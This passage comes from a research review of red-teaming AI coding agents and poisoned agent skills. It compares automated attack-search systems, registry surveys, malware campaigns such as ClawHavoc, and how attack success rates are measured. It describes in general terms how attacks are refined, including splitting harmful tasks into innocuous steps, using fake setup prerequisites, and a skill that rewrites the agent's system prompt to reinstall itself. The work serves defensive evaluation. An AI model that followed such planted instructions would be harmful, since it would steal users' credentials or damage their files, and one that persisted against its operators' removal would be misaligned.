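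Each memory entry holds the full record of a successful attack and the attacking agent's own analysis of it. For a new task, the program retrieves the three entries with the highest value of

$$S = S_{\text{scenario}} + S_{\text{description}} - 0.02\,L,$$

where the first two terms measure how similar the old and new tasks are and $L$ is the length of the old attack. A ten-step attack therefore loses 0.2 points, which favours attacks that worked quickly. The memory starts empty and fills up as the program moves through the test cases.

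After each query, a deterministic script checks the sandbox to see whether the harm occurred. It labels the outcome as a rejection, a failure to carry out the action, or a success, and gives a reason, such as that the file the agent was supposed to delete still exists. These findings also guide the next attempt. An agent can easily accept a request and still fail to carry it out. Of 810 plain requests for risky actions sent to an agent called OpenCodeInterpreter, 55.5% succeeded. Each of the four jailbreak methods used alone had a lower success rate, probably because a rewritten request didn't always produce code that carried out the action.

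RedCodeAgent succeeded on 72.5% of the same cases. With retries, the best of the four jailbreak methods reached 59.1%. The plain request was the strongest baseline on a single attempt, but it wasn't included in the retry comparison. Microsoft's summary of the research, *RedCodeAgent*, reports an average time per case of 121 seconds for RedCodeAgent and 36 seconds for a plain request, so a tester could send the plain request three times while RedCodeAgent runs once. It isn't clear how much of RedCodeAgent's 17-point lead over a single plain request would remain after those retries.

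RedCodeAgent solved 82 cases that no baseline did. Its gains on commercial products were smaller, from 62.6% to 72.7% on Cursor and from 61.0% to 69.9% on Codeium. Guo and colleagues found that RedCodeAgent's memory was necessary for good performance, but that filling it in advance or changing the order of its entries made little difference.

### Writing tests for a new set of tools

All these searches need harmful tasks to test, and a company with its own tools may not find a suitable benchmark. *Agent vs. Agent* (Kulkarni, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents two programs for this case. AgentHarm-Gen reads descriptions of a set of tools, writes harmful tasks that would use them, and writes a grading program for each task. The grader checks whether the agent called the required tools in the right order, and a judge model assesses from the final answer whether the agent completed the task. Red-Agent-Reflect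 then attacks the agent, keeping the parts of each request that worked and revising those that failed.

The researchers generated 71 tasks from a collection of 174 tools and added 44 from AgentHarm. On the AgentHarm tasks, Red-Agent-Reflect had four attempts per request, and the baseline was the best of four ready-made versions of the same request, so extra tries alone can't explain the difference. The average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.62 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, from 0.20 to 0.52 for o4-mini and from 0.73 to 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The paper also calls these success rates, but they are averages of a score and not shares of successful attacks.)

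The agents refused nearly all the generated tasks at first. Two rounds of refinement raised GPT-4o's score from 0.02 to 0.45, but the other four models stayed between 0.13 and 0.26. The successful revisions often broke the task into specific steps that looked harmless individually. Complying with such requests is a weakness in an agent, but the revisions also make the grading harder to trust, because a revised request could satisfy a checklist of tool calls while asking for something less harmful than the original task.

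Later attempts added less to the score. Against GPT-4o on the AgentHarm tasks, the first two reflections added 0.29 and 0.08, and the eighth attempt added 0.01. Here too, the score depended on the attacking model. When Qwen 2.5 72B, a smaller model, replaced DeepSeek R1, the score against GPT-4o was 0.60, below the 0.62 that the ready-made requests achieved without any search.

### How the designs compare

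| Design | What it remembers | Feedback | What it rewards | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-MAP | Best attack in each cell and a record of tool steps | Trajectory and a level from 0 to 3 | More complete harm within each cell | $3.85 to $13.67 per environment |
| AgentVigil | A tree of templates and their scores | Success or failure on each task | Success rate and newly broken tasks | 30 or 100 new templates, each tried on several tasks |
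| RedCodeAgent | Successful attacks on earlier tasks | Sandbox result with a reason | Success, with short attacks preferred for reuse | About 121 seconds per case |
| Red-Agent-Reflect | Earlier attempts at the same task | Replies, tool calls and unmet criteria | Grader's score | Usually up to four runs per task |

*Four search designs tested on agents with tools. T-MAP's costs are for GPT-5-mini as the target.*

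None of the four studies tested its design on skills. SkillAttack and SkillJect are closest to Red-Agent-Reflect, since they use earlier attempts at an attack to write the next one. Some features of the other designs already appear in skill testing. SEFZ chooses among families of edits with a rule similar in purpose to AgentVigil's, and both SEFZ and SkillFuzz reward new behavior. AutoSkillHarm does for skills roughly what AgentHarm-Gen does for tools, writing an attack and a program to check for the harm. The main ideas missing from these skill-testing methods are an archive that keeps different kinds of attack and a memory that carries successful attacks from one skill to another.

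A memory of old attacks can go out of date when a developer changes the model or its tools. Mao, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agent*, argue that most automated red-teaming preserves attacks or benchmarks without recording the conditions that made the agent vulnerable. Their search uses one agent to study another and is meant to produce reusable knowledge of those conditions. They focus on agents such as Claude Code and Codex. For example, a tester might learn that an agent runs a skill's bundled scripts without reading them, and could still use that knowledge after a particular attack stopped working.

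An archive would work fairly well for hostile prompts against an unchanged skill. The rows could still be kinds of harm, but a developer would learn more if the columns were the skill's sensitive operations instead of styles of wording. Filling a row would then show several ways to cause the same harm, each of which might need its own fix. SkillAttack already lists these operations in its audit, but its search stops at the first successful attack.

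The cost of searching for attacks on popular skills looks manageable. At T-MAP's cost for the file environment, which had the longest trajectories, separate searches on 100 skills would cost about $1,400 with GPT-5-mini as the target. A stronger target would cost considerably more, since running Opus 4.6 in the code environment cost $20.51 for the target alone. Building an archive of poisoned skills would also cost more, because each candidate would need runs on several user tasks.

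## What public registries and incidents show

Researchers wrote most of the poisoned skills in these tests. Surveys of public registries can show whether other people publish skills with the same weaknesses, and reports of real campaigns can show how attackers use them. Both are easy to overinterpret because researchers count very different things under similar names.

### Flagged skills and confirmed malicious ones

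Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They removed duplicates, near-empty files, skills not in English and skills whose source was gone, which left 31,132. Their program, SkillScan, checks each skill with text-matching rules and a set of open-source classifiers. If either marks a skill as suspicious, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads it and judges whether the problem is real. This process flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1%, as having at least one vulnerability.

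"Vulnerability" here includes deliberate malware, careless code and patterns that might be harmless, because SkillScan can't reliably tell them apart. About half of the flagged skills (12.8% of the total) had only low-severity patterns, such as relying on a software library without fixing its version. Another 8.1% had ambiguous patterns, such as sending data to an outside address. The remaining 5.2% had patterns that the researchers consider strong signs of malicious intent, such as collecting access keys. But when they reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in only 23.

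Prompt injection was the rarest category in Liu and colleagues' audit, at 0.7%. The security company Snyk (2026) put it at 36% in the headline of its February 2026 audit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation in plain language is hard to detect, which may explain part of the gap, but a gap this large suggests that the two audits also used the term differently.

To check SkillScan, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing its output. It flagged 60 of them, 52 correctly, and missed 11 that the researchers considered vulnerable. These errors nearly cancel out. With a sensitivity of 82.5% (the share of vulnerable skills it flags) and a specificity of 94.2% (the share of clean skills it passes), the standard correction gives

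$$\frac{0.261 + 0.942 - 1}{0.825 + 0.942 - 1} \approx 26.5\%.$$

Liu and colleagues estimate that the true figure behind their 26.1% count is between 23% and 30%, allowing for sampling error and the model's inconsistency. This supports the count, but the human labellers used the same 14 patterns as the program and also read the skills without running them. In a pilot that ran 25 skills, 72% showed exploitable behavior. Those 25 were high-confidence cases, so multiplying 26.1% by 72% would not give the rate of exploitable skills in the registries.

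In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate malware among 98,380 skills collected from the same two registries in January 2026. Text-matching rules and a GPT-5.2 agent narrowed these to 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two reviewers confirmed 157 of those as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. One was named as a calculator but gave an outsider control of the user's computer.

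The 0.16% figure is a lower bound, and the true rate may be much higher, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that they had missed an attack in 1.9% of them, which suggests about 78 more malicious skills across all 4,130. Another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that hadn't fired in the time allowed. These triggers aren't necessarily malicious, but if one in ten were, that would add about 385 malicious skills, more than twice as many as the researchers confirmed. The researchers also didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, so the figure excludes any attacks in those.

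The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them. The researchers treat this as independent confirmation of their findings, though a cautious maintainer might remove almost anything a security team complained about. Even if the true share of malicious skills were several times higher than this count implies, it would be far below the 5.2% that the first survey labelled likely malicious. Much of the code that looks like theft, such as code that reads access keys, also appears in legitimate skills that log in to a service.

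### Two figures of 26%

SkillAttack's highest success rate on popular skills was also 26%, but the match with the first survey's figure is a coincidence, and the two figures do not measure the same problem.

The survey's 26.1% is the share of skills with flagged patterns, without any test on an agent. SkillAttack's 26% is the share of skills on which one agent, in repeated trial runs, carried out or attempted something harmful. SkillAttack's sample was popular skills on ClawHub, while the survey covered tens of thousands of skills, popular or not, on two other registries.

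The two methods could pick out different skills. The survey counts a library without a fixed version as a vulnerability, but a customer of the document assistant can't do much with it. The PDF skill might contain nothing that SkillScan looks for and still overwrite somebody's file when a hostile prompt supplies its name. To find out how often a flagged flaw leads to a working exploit, someone would have to run the search on a random sample of flagged and unflagged skills from the same registry.

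### Why crude attacks fail and refined ones work

A malicious skill on a registry may not achieve anything. When Jia and colleagues tested malicious skills collected from public sources, agents refused or ignored most of the embedded instructions. Skills produced by SkillJect's refinement loop, however, succeed most of the time on most models. These results are compatible because the attacks are very different.

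In the June version of the SkillJect experiments, harmful commands written openly into SKILL.md never worked on any of ten models, while SkillJect's attacks had an average success rate of over 80% on the four main models. When both methods used the same skills and harmful scripts, SkillJect averaged 69.1%, compared with 32.3% for SKILL-INJECT's handwritten method. Since the scripts were the same, the difference comes from how the instructions present them and from SkillJect having several tries to improve those instructions.

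A collection of malicious skills from public registries contains whatever attackers happened to publish, so its average success rate can be accurate and still greatly understate how well a few of the skills work. If 990 of 1,000 skills never work on a certain agent and the other ten work 80% of the time, the average is 0.8%.

Refined attacks also work less well against some models. On a subset of 30 skills, SkillJect succeeded 95.8% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-flash but only 28.7% against GPT-5.4 and 29.2% against Opus 4.6. The last two models give users some protection from both kinds of attack, but not when someone follows a skill's setup instructions by hand.

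### ClawHavoc

The largest early campaign relied on setup instructions. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub for *ClawHavoc* (2026) and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which appeared to belong to a single campaign. Koi wrote the report in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

The malicious skills Koi described were disguised as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube tools and other popular utilities. Their documentation told the reader to first install a helper program, which was malware that steals passwords, browser data and the contents of crypto wallets. The campaign confirms that strangers publish malicious skills in bulk. Either an agent or its owner might follow the instruction to install the malware, and Koi's account doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't show how often agents did.

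OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* counts 28 malicious skills from 27 to 29 January and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. Both teams traced malware to the same server, so adding their counts together would probably count many skills twice.

Later collections are just as repetitive. Of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite, a pattern the paper attributes to a few large campaigns. In the January 2026 crawl of the other two registries, one publisher accounted for 54.1% of the confirmed malicious skills, most of them templated imitations of known brands. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) groups 82 hidden malicious skills by aim and finds mostly credential theft and malicious installers.

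When a few publishers account for most of the malware, the share of malicious skills depends heavily on where and when someone looks.

| What the researchers counted | Registry and date | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flagged pattern | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | 26.1% |
| A high-severity pattern | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | 5.2% |
| Malicious behavior, confirmed by running and review | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 0.16% |
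| Malicious skills found in Koi's first audit | ClawHub, early 2026 | 11.9% |
| Malicious skills found by Koi's later count | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | about 7.7% |

*Five shares from the two surveys by Liu and colleagues and from Koi. The ClawHub percentages are calculated from Koi's counts.*

Koi's later count of malicious skills was higher, at 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share fell.

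Real attackers don't seem to use the most effective methods from the laboratory. In SKILL-INJECT, harmful actions succeeded more often when placed in scripts than in plain instructions. But in the confirmed malicious skills from January, 84.2% of the vulnerabilities were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in executable code. Many of those SKILL.md instructions call for downloading and running a script from elsewhere, which makes the contrast a little less sharp.

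ClawHub began screening skills after the first reports. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May 2026. Two reused the ClawHavoc lure with a new server and different malware. Another gave financial advice that always led to links that earned its publisher a commission. A deterministic evaluator that checks only for stolen or deleted files would have recorded a run of that skill as safe.

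### Installs, users and victims

The largest install counts come from Vercel's registry, skills.sh. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* (Zenity Labs, 2026) describes an attacker who copied the skills of the AI tool Paperclip under a similar name and at first left them harmless. The copies were collecting installs by 5 July. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide that directed agents to download and run a program that stole credentials. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. By then, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the skills combined.

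The counter doesn't identify unique users, and the 1.7 million total combines several skills that refer to one another, so it isn't a count of people. Individual skills showed counts near 300,000, so if people usually installed the family together, it may have been installed only about 300,000 times, including repeat installs by the same person. Some installs also date from before 11 July, when the skill files were still clean.

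A user of a malicious version became a victim only if the malicious program ran and credentials reached the attacker. An agent was supposed to open the setup guide only when it had to install or start Paperclip, and many agents would never have had a reason to, though running the attacker's copy of Paperclip could also trigger the theft. Zenity Labs observed the program collecting credentials in its own test environment, which shows that the attack could work, but says it doesn't know how many unique victims there were. Koi gives no install or victim counts for ClawHavoc.

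Press coverage can blur these distinctions. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* gives no victim count to support its headline, and according to the article, Zenity Labs could not tell how many people the attack had affected.

In a press release for its new skill-testing service, Zenity (2026) reports dozens of malicious skills in public registries, including one with more than 250,000 installs that went undetected for several months. Another instructed the agent to change its own system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. This is a real example of a skill that sets up harm for a later session, like SkillHarm's deferred attacks. Zenity has a product to promote, but other researchers could check the specific behaviors it describes.

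### Whether attackers use automated search

No known report describes an attacker in these campaigns using automated search to refine a skill against a test agent. The automation visible in ClawHavoc is simpler. Hundreds of its skills had nearly identical text and names that differed only in a few random characters, as if a script had published them.

Attackers could fill a registry with malware without searching for better attacks, and they may not have had much reason to search. Copying a template takes almost no effort, and if one installation in a thousand leads to a theft, 100,000 installations of a skill would still lead to 100 thefts.

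Attackers may be running automated searches that no one has reported. They can run a loop like SkillJect's in private, so an investigator can find out what the finished skill does but not how many drafts came before it. Even ClawHavoc's template could have come from a search, although its crudeness makes that unlikely. Mass campaigns are also easier to find than a single refined skill, because one recognised copy leads investigators to hundreds of others. The known cases therefore probably make attackers look cruder than they are.

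Some attackers adapt. The one behind the Paperclip copies also published malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Defenders caught the first package in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks after turning malicious. On 30 July the attacker added another way to start the theft. The record does not show whether a person or a program devised the change, or whether anyone tested it on an agent first. A model provider might be able to tell, if it noticed an account running hundreds of slightly different versions of the same skill.

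Hostile prompts against benign skills would be even harder to detect from outside. They leave the published skill unchanged, so a registry audit can't find them, and the evidence would be in the agent operator's private logs.

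## How attack success is counted and compared

Laboratory tests, like surveys of registries, use one name for several different quantities. The five main studies of skill attacks all report an attack success rate, but they differ in what they count as one attack, how many tries they allow and what the attack must achieve to succeed.

| | SKILL-INJECT | SkillSafetyBench | SkillHarm | SkillAttack | SkillJect |
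|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | A line in the skill, sometimes also a script or the description | The skill and the files around it | Any file in the skill | Only the user's prompt | SKILL.md and an added script |
| Unit counted | Injection paired with a user task | Attack case | Attack sample | Skill | Skill paired with a type of harm |
| Attempts allowed | 1, or about 5 in repeated tests | 1 | 1 | Up to 25 | Up to 6 |
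| Adaptive | No | No | No, though trial runs filtered the set | Yes | Yes |
| Harness | Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI | Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Kimi Code CLI | Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode | OpenClaw | Claude Code and one other |
| Models | 12, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.5 | 7, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 | 8, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | 10, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 | 4 in the main test, including Sonnet 4.6 |
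| What decides success | Judge model | Deterministic evaluator | Deterministic evaluator | Judge model | Judge model |
| Does attempted harm count? | Yes, if the agent ran the harmful command | Only if it leaves the specified evidence | No | Yes | Yes, if the script ran |

*How the main studies of skill attacks arrive at a success rate. SkillJect's entries describe the June 2026 version.*

A reader can compare models in a column if they ran in the same harness. Comparisons between columns are much riskier, even where the entries match. SkillSafetyBench and SkillHarm are the closest pair. Both use tasks from SkillsBench, give an honest user a poisoned skill, run each attack once in the main test, and check the result with a program, and they have three agents in common.

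| Agent | SkillSafetyBench | SkillHarm, immediate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 86.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 63.8% |

*Attack success rates of the three agents that both benchmarks tested.*

The rates for the two Codex agents nearly double, and Gemini 3 Flash goes from the most vulnerable of the three to the least. (Its gap from the others is small enough to be chance in the first column, but not in the second.) Differences between the attacks probably explain most of this. Jin and colleagues required some attacks in each of their six risk areas to succeed against strong agents, but they kept individual cases that failed. SkillHarm's filter removed attacks with a weak cover story. A success rate therefore depends on who wrote the attacks as well as on the agent, and a 40-point difference between two benchmarks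 may not reflect any difference between the agents.

Some figures don't belong in the table. SEFZ's 29.9%, for example, is the share of skills whose safety rules an agent broke with no attacker present.

### Sonnet 4.5 at 46% and at 17%

Reported success rates can differ even for a single benchmark. In one version of Schmotz and colleagues' paper, Sonnet 4.5 carries out 61.0% of the obvious injections in Claude Code (50 of 82). In the version dated 26 February 2026, it carries out 46.3% (38 of 82). The running text of the February version still quotes some of the higher rates for contextual injections, so the lower figures in its tables are probably the revised ones. Both versions use the same models and number of cases, so the change presumably comes from the runs or from how the judge scored them.

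The revision also changes other results. With a warning policy in place, Haiku 4.5 carried out 2.9% of contextual injections and GPT-5.2 carried out 6.5%, compared with 42.4% and 33.1% in the earlier version, so warnings look far more useful. The share of obvious injections that succeeded at least once over repeated attempts now ranges from 17% to 83% depending on the model, instead of from 72% to 92%. SkillAttack's search reached 73% to 93%, so the objection that prewritten variants do about as well no longer holds.

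When Duan and colleagues reran the obvious injections on Sonnet 4.5 as a baseline, only 17% succeeded.

| | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
| Cases | 82 injections paired with tasks | 30 skills, one per injection |
| Judge | A model that reads the final answer, the working directory and a log of shell commands | Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which reads the trajectory, the changed files and the final answer |
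| Standard of success | Evidence that the agent executed the injected instructions | Evidence that the agent carried out or attempted the harm |
| Prompt | An ordinary user task | What Duan and colleagues call "the corresponding malicious prompt" from the dataset |
| Result | 46.3% | 17% |

*Two tests of Sonnet 4.5 on SKILL-INJECT's obvious injections.*

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although 17% of 30 skills is only five successes. If the underlying rates were equal and the cases independent, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

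The change in cases doesn't explain much by itself either. The original counts an injection once per task, while the rerun counts each injection only once, so injections with many tasks count more in the original. But if the five skills that were successfully attacked in OpenClaw were also the only vulnerable ones in Claude Code, they would need nearly eight tasks each to produce 38 successes, and the average is under three.

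The judge could matter more. To produce the whole gap, the second judge would have to be very poor, missing about 64% of the attacks that the first one counted, but a smaller error could still explain part of it. The standard of success should, if anything, narrow the gap, because the rerun counts attempts as successes.

The prompts are harder to assess. SKILL-INJECT's tasks are harmless requests, and Duan and colleagues may be using "malicious" loosely. If their prompts did sound hostile, Sonnet might have refused more often. The harness is also a plausible cause, because OpenClaw may make Sonnet less likely to open a skill or run its scripts, but Duan and colleagues don't report how often Sonnet did either.

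Because all of these changed at once, and may have worked against each other, nobody can attribute the 29 points to any one of them. Each judge could score the other study's recordings, which would answer part of the question without new runs. Measuring the effect of the harness would require running the same 30 skills with the same tasks in both Claude Code and OpenClaw, then scoring every run with one judge. For contextual injections, Sonnet's rate was 32.4% in the February version and 20% in the rerun, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 41 skills.

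### Moving a model to another harness

An appendix to *SkillHarm* compares harnesses more cleanly, because the attacks and evaluators stay the same. The researchers reran the models from their most and least vulnerable agents, GPT-5.4 in Codex and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, in OpenCode. GPT-5.4 became less vulnerable to both kinds of attack. Opus 4.7 became more vulnerable, especially to deferred attacks, whose success rate rose from 9.4% to 39.5%.

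| | Immediate attacks | Deferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two models in their own harnesses | 58.9 points | 59.9 points |
| Gap with both models in OpenCode | 41.0 points | 10.5 points |
| Part of the gap that disappears | 17.9 points | 49.4 points |

*Differences between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, calculated from SkillHarm's published rates.*

The model accounts for most of the gap on immediate attacks, but most of the gap on deferred attacks disappears when the harness is the same. The 9.4% is therefore largely due to the harness rather than Opus itself.

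Opus's low attack success rate (ASR) in Claude Code seems to come more from the model using fewer skill files there than from the harness blocking harmful actions. This is less reassuring than the researchers' view that Claude Code's security explains part of the low rate. On immediate attacks, Opus was about equally likely to cause harm in either harness once it had engaged with the poisoned file, with a conditional ASR of 41.3% in Claude Code and 40.5% in OpenCode. But it engaged with the file less often in Claude Code, at about 66% compared with 87% in OpenCode on immediate attacks, and about 23% compared with 74% on deferred attacks. Opus also refused more immediate attacks in OpenCode, as it might if it were reading more of the poisoned files.

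The experiment doesn't include Opus in Codex or GPT-5.4 in Claude Code, so the gaps between the models in OpenCode may not hold in other harnesses. The effect of a harness can depend on the model, as it did for GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7 in SkillSafetyBench.

### Errors by judge models and by programs

Suppose a poisoned PDF skill includes an instruction to send each finished document to an outside server. A judge model reading the trajectory might count the attack as a success because the agent reports sending the file, even if it never did. The judge might also give different verdicts on the same trajectory if run twice.

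A deterministic evaluator always gives the same verdict on the same evidence, but that verdict can be wrong. If it checks the server for a file with a certain name, it will miss a document that the agent compressed and renamed before sending. If it treats missing original files as sabotage, it will falsely report an attack when the user asked the agent to delete them.

Of the candidate attacks that SkillHarm's reviewing agent discarded, 6% had an evaluator that reported harm where there was none. These made up about 2% of all candidates. The human check of 20 kept attacks found no faulty evaluators, but with a sample that small, the true share among kept attacks could be as high as about 14%.

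Three experts reviewed all 155 SkillSafetyBench cases and their evaluators, and Jin and colleagues revised the cases that scored badly or that the reviewers disagreed on. Two judge models, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1, then assessed each case on points such as whether its evaluator checked for the attack described. They passed more than 85% of the cases on every point and agreed with each other more than 91% of the time. These figures concern the design of the tests. The evaluators also agreed with GPT-5.5 on the outcomes of runs more than 92% of the time, which is more relevant to the success rates.

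Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the other. Two judges who each said "refused" at random in 5% of runs would agree on about 90% of runs without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For SkillHarm's labels of engagement and refusal, GPT-5.4 and a human annotator had kappas of 0.91 and 0.96. The researchers also had Sonnet 5 relabel every trajectory, and its kappas with GPT-5.4 were 0.85 and 0.94. Two models can share a blind spot, so the human comparison is better evidence, but it covers only 50 trajectories.

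Neither Schmotz and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues report how often their judges agreed with people, which is one reason the gap between 46.3% and 17% is hard to interpret.

### How developers' figures grow with more attempts

Some developers now break down prompt injection results by number of attempts in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. They mostly test instructions planted in material the agent reads, such as web pages and emails, rather than in skills. The results are still the best evidence of how much the success rate for a single attempt understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

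The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three data points from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, from tests in which the agent operates a graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a passage of Anthropic's system card with figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from a newer benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

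| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction from equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

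*Prompt injection success by number of attempts. The last column is calculated from the one-attempt rate.*

The success rate rises steeply with more attempts but, as with SkillAttack's retries, more slowly than it would if every attempt had the same chance of success. On the newer benchmark, attacks allowed 15 attempts succeed about ten times as often as those allowed one.

The setting can affect attack success even more than the number of attempts. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but in the graphical interface, the product's safeguards lowered the attack success rate at 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

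Opus 5's 2.0% was the lowest rate of the models compared. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison, and according to TechFeed the company also helped develop the benchmark, which replaced an older one that Claude models had nearly saturated. An outside group would need to repeat the test before anyone put much weight on the size of the lead.

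The benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, or about 40 per scenario, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). This suggests that the 15 attempts come from a fixed set. If so, the test measures the effect of repeated and varied attacks, but not what an attacker could do by studying Opus 5's responses and writing new ones. The Space Lab also reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time without the product's safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them.

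Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its current model, Opus 5.5, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection evaluation it includes. But in agentic tests without the product's safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. A model can therefore get better at resisting injections while becoming more willing to help a hostile user, which is another reason to count poisoned skills and hostile prompts separately.

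For its three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI instead reports average success rates per attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives these as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol's rate is the highest of the three, but Sol was the most robust of them on the benchmark in Anthropic's card. The card for the earlier GPT-5.5 gave a single score with no breakdown by attempts, according to a comparison by VentureBeat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

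A stronger attacker can raise the success rate as much as extra attempts do. OpenAI compared its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with human red-teamers on the same kind of test against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. Reports of a low success rate therefore need to identify the attacker.

Model rankings can also change between single-prompt and multi-turn tests of chatbots. A Cisco study, described in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, tested 15 models both ways. The attack success rate rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% in longer conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Opus 4.6, but fell from 64.9% to 30.9% for Amazon's Nova Micro. Extra tries alone can't lower the rate, so the two tests must have used attacks of different strength. That difference could also explain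 part of the increase for the other models.

A good score on injections in web pages does not guarantee that an agent will resist a poisoned skill. GPT-5.5 followed 20.8% of the planted injections within 15 attempts, but on the first attempt in Codex it carried out 81.4% of SkillHarm's immediate attacks and 41.8% of SkillSafetyBench's. The attacks and harnesses also differ, so skills may not fully explain the difference.

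### An experiment that would measure the gap

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that adaptive attacks could defeat defences that had passed fixed tests. No study has yet compared the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks on skills while keeping the skills, model, harness, attacker's access and evaluator the same.

For hostile prompts, let $F$ be the share of skills on which one prewritten prompt succeeds in one run. $R(n)$ is the share on which it succeeds at least once in $n$ runs, $V(n)$ the share after trying $n$ different prompts written in advance, and $A(n)$ the share after $n$ prompts that each draw on the earlier runs. The same attacking model should write all of them from the same audit of the skill. Then

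$$A(n) - F = \underbrace{[R(n) - F]}_{\text{repetition}} + \underbrace{[V(n) - R(n)]}_{\text{variety}} + \underbrace{[A(n) - V(n)]}_{\text{feedback}}.$$

SkillAttack measured something close to $A(25)$ and $F$, so its results combine all three parts. Another set of runs with the trajectory withheld would show how much of the feedback effect depends on the trajectory.

A team comparing attack methods should give each the same number of runs of the target agent. It should also report how many calls the attacking model made, since analysing trajectories takes extra calls. The program that decides the final score should be separate from the judge that guides the search, and the search should have no access to that program. Otherwise the search may learn to satisfy the judge. The team should report completed and attempted harm separately, and have people check a sample of both successes and failures.

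Poisoned skills need a different final scoring step, because a publisher can test many times but releases only one package. Each method would be allowed $n$ test runs on a copy of the agent, and its best version would then be scored on user tasks that weren't used in those runs. Testing the same skill $n$ times would leave the publisher with only one version to release, so a method could improve its score only by varying the skill or using feedback from the tests.

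Reliably detecting a 10-point increase in success rate from feedback would take about 230 skills, if the adaptive and non-adaptive methods gave different outcomes on 30% of skills. Running each of the three repeated methods 25 times per skill would then take about 17,000 runs for one agent, or fewer if each search stops at its first success. Testing a defence would also require a new search against the defended agent.

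Every set of runs should also record whether the agent completed the user's task. SkillHarm's deferred attacks succeeded far less often against Opus 4.7 in Claude Code than against GPT-5.5 in Codex, but the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and the attack failed was 16.7% for both. In 74.0% of Opus's runs, the attack failed but the agent didn't complete the task either.
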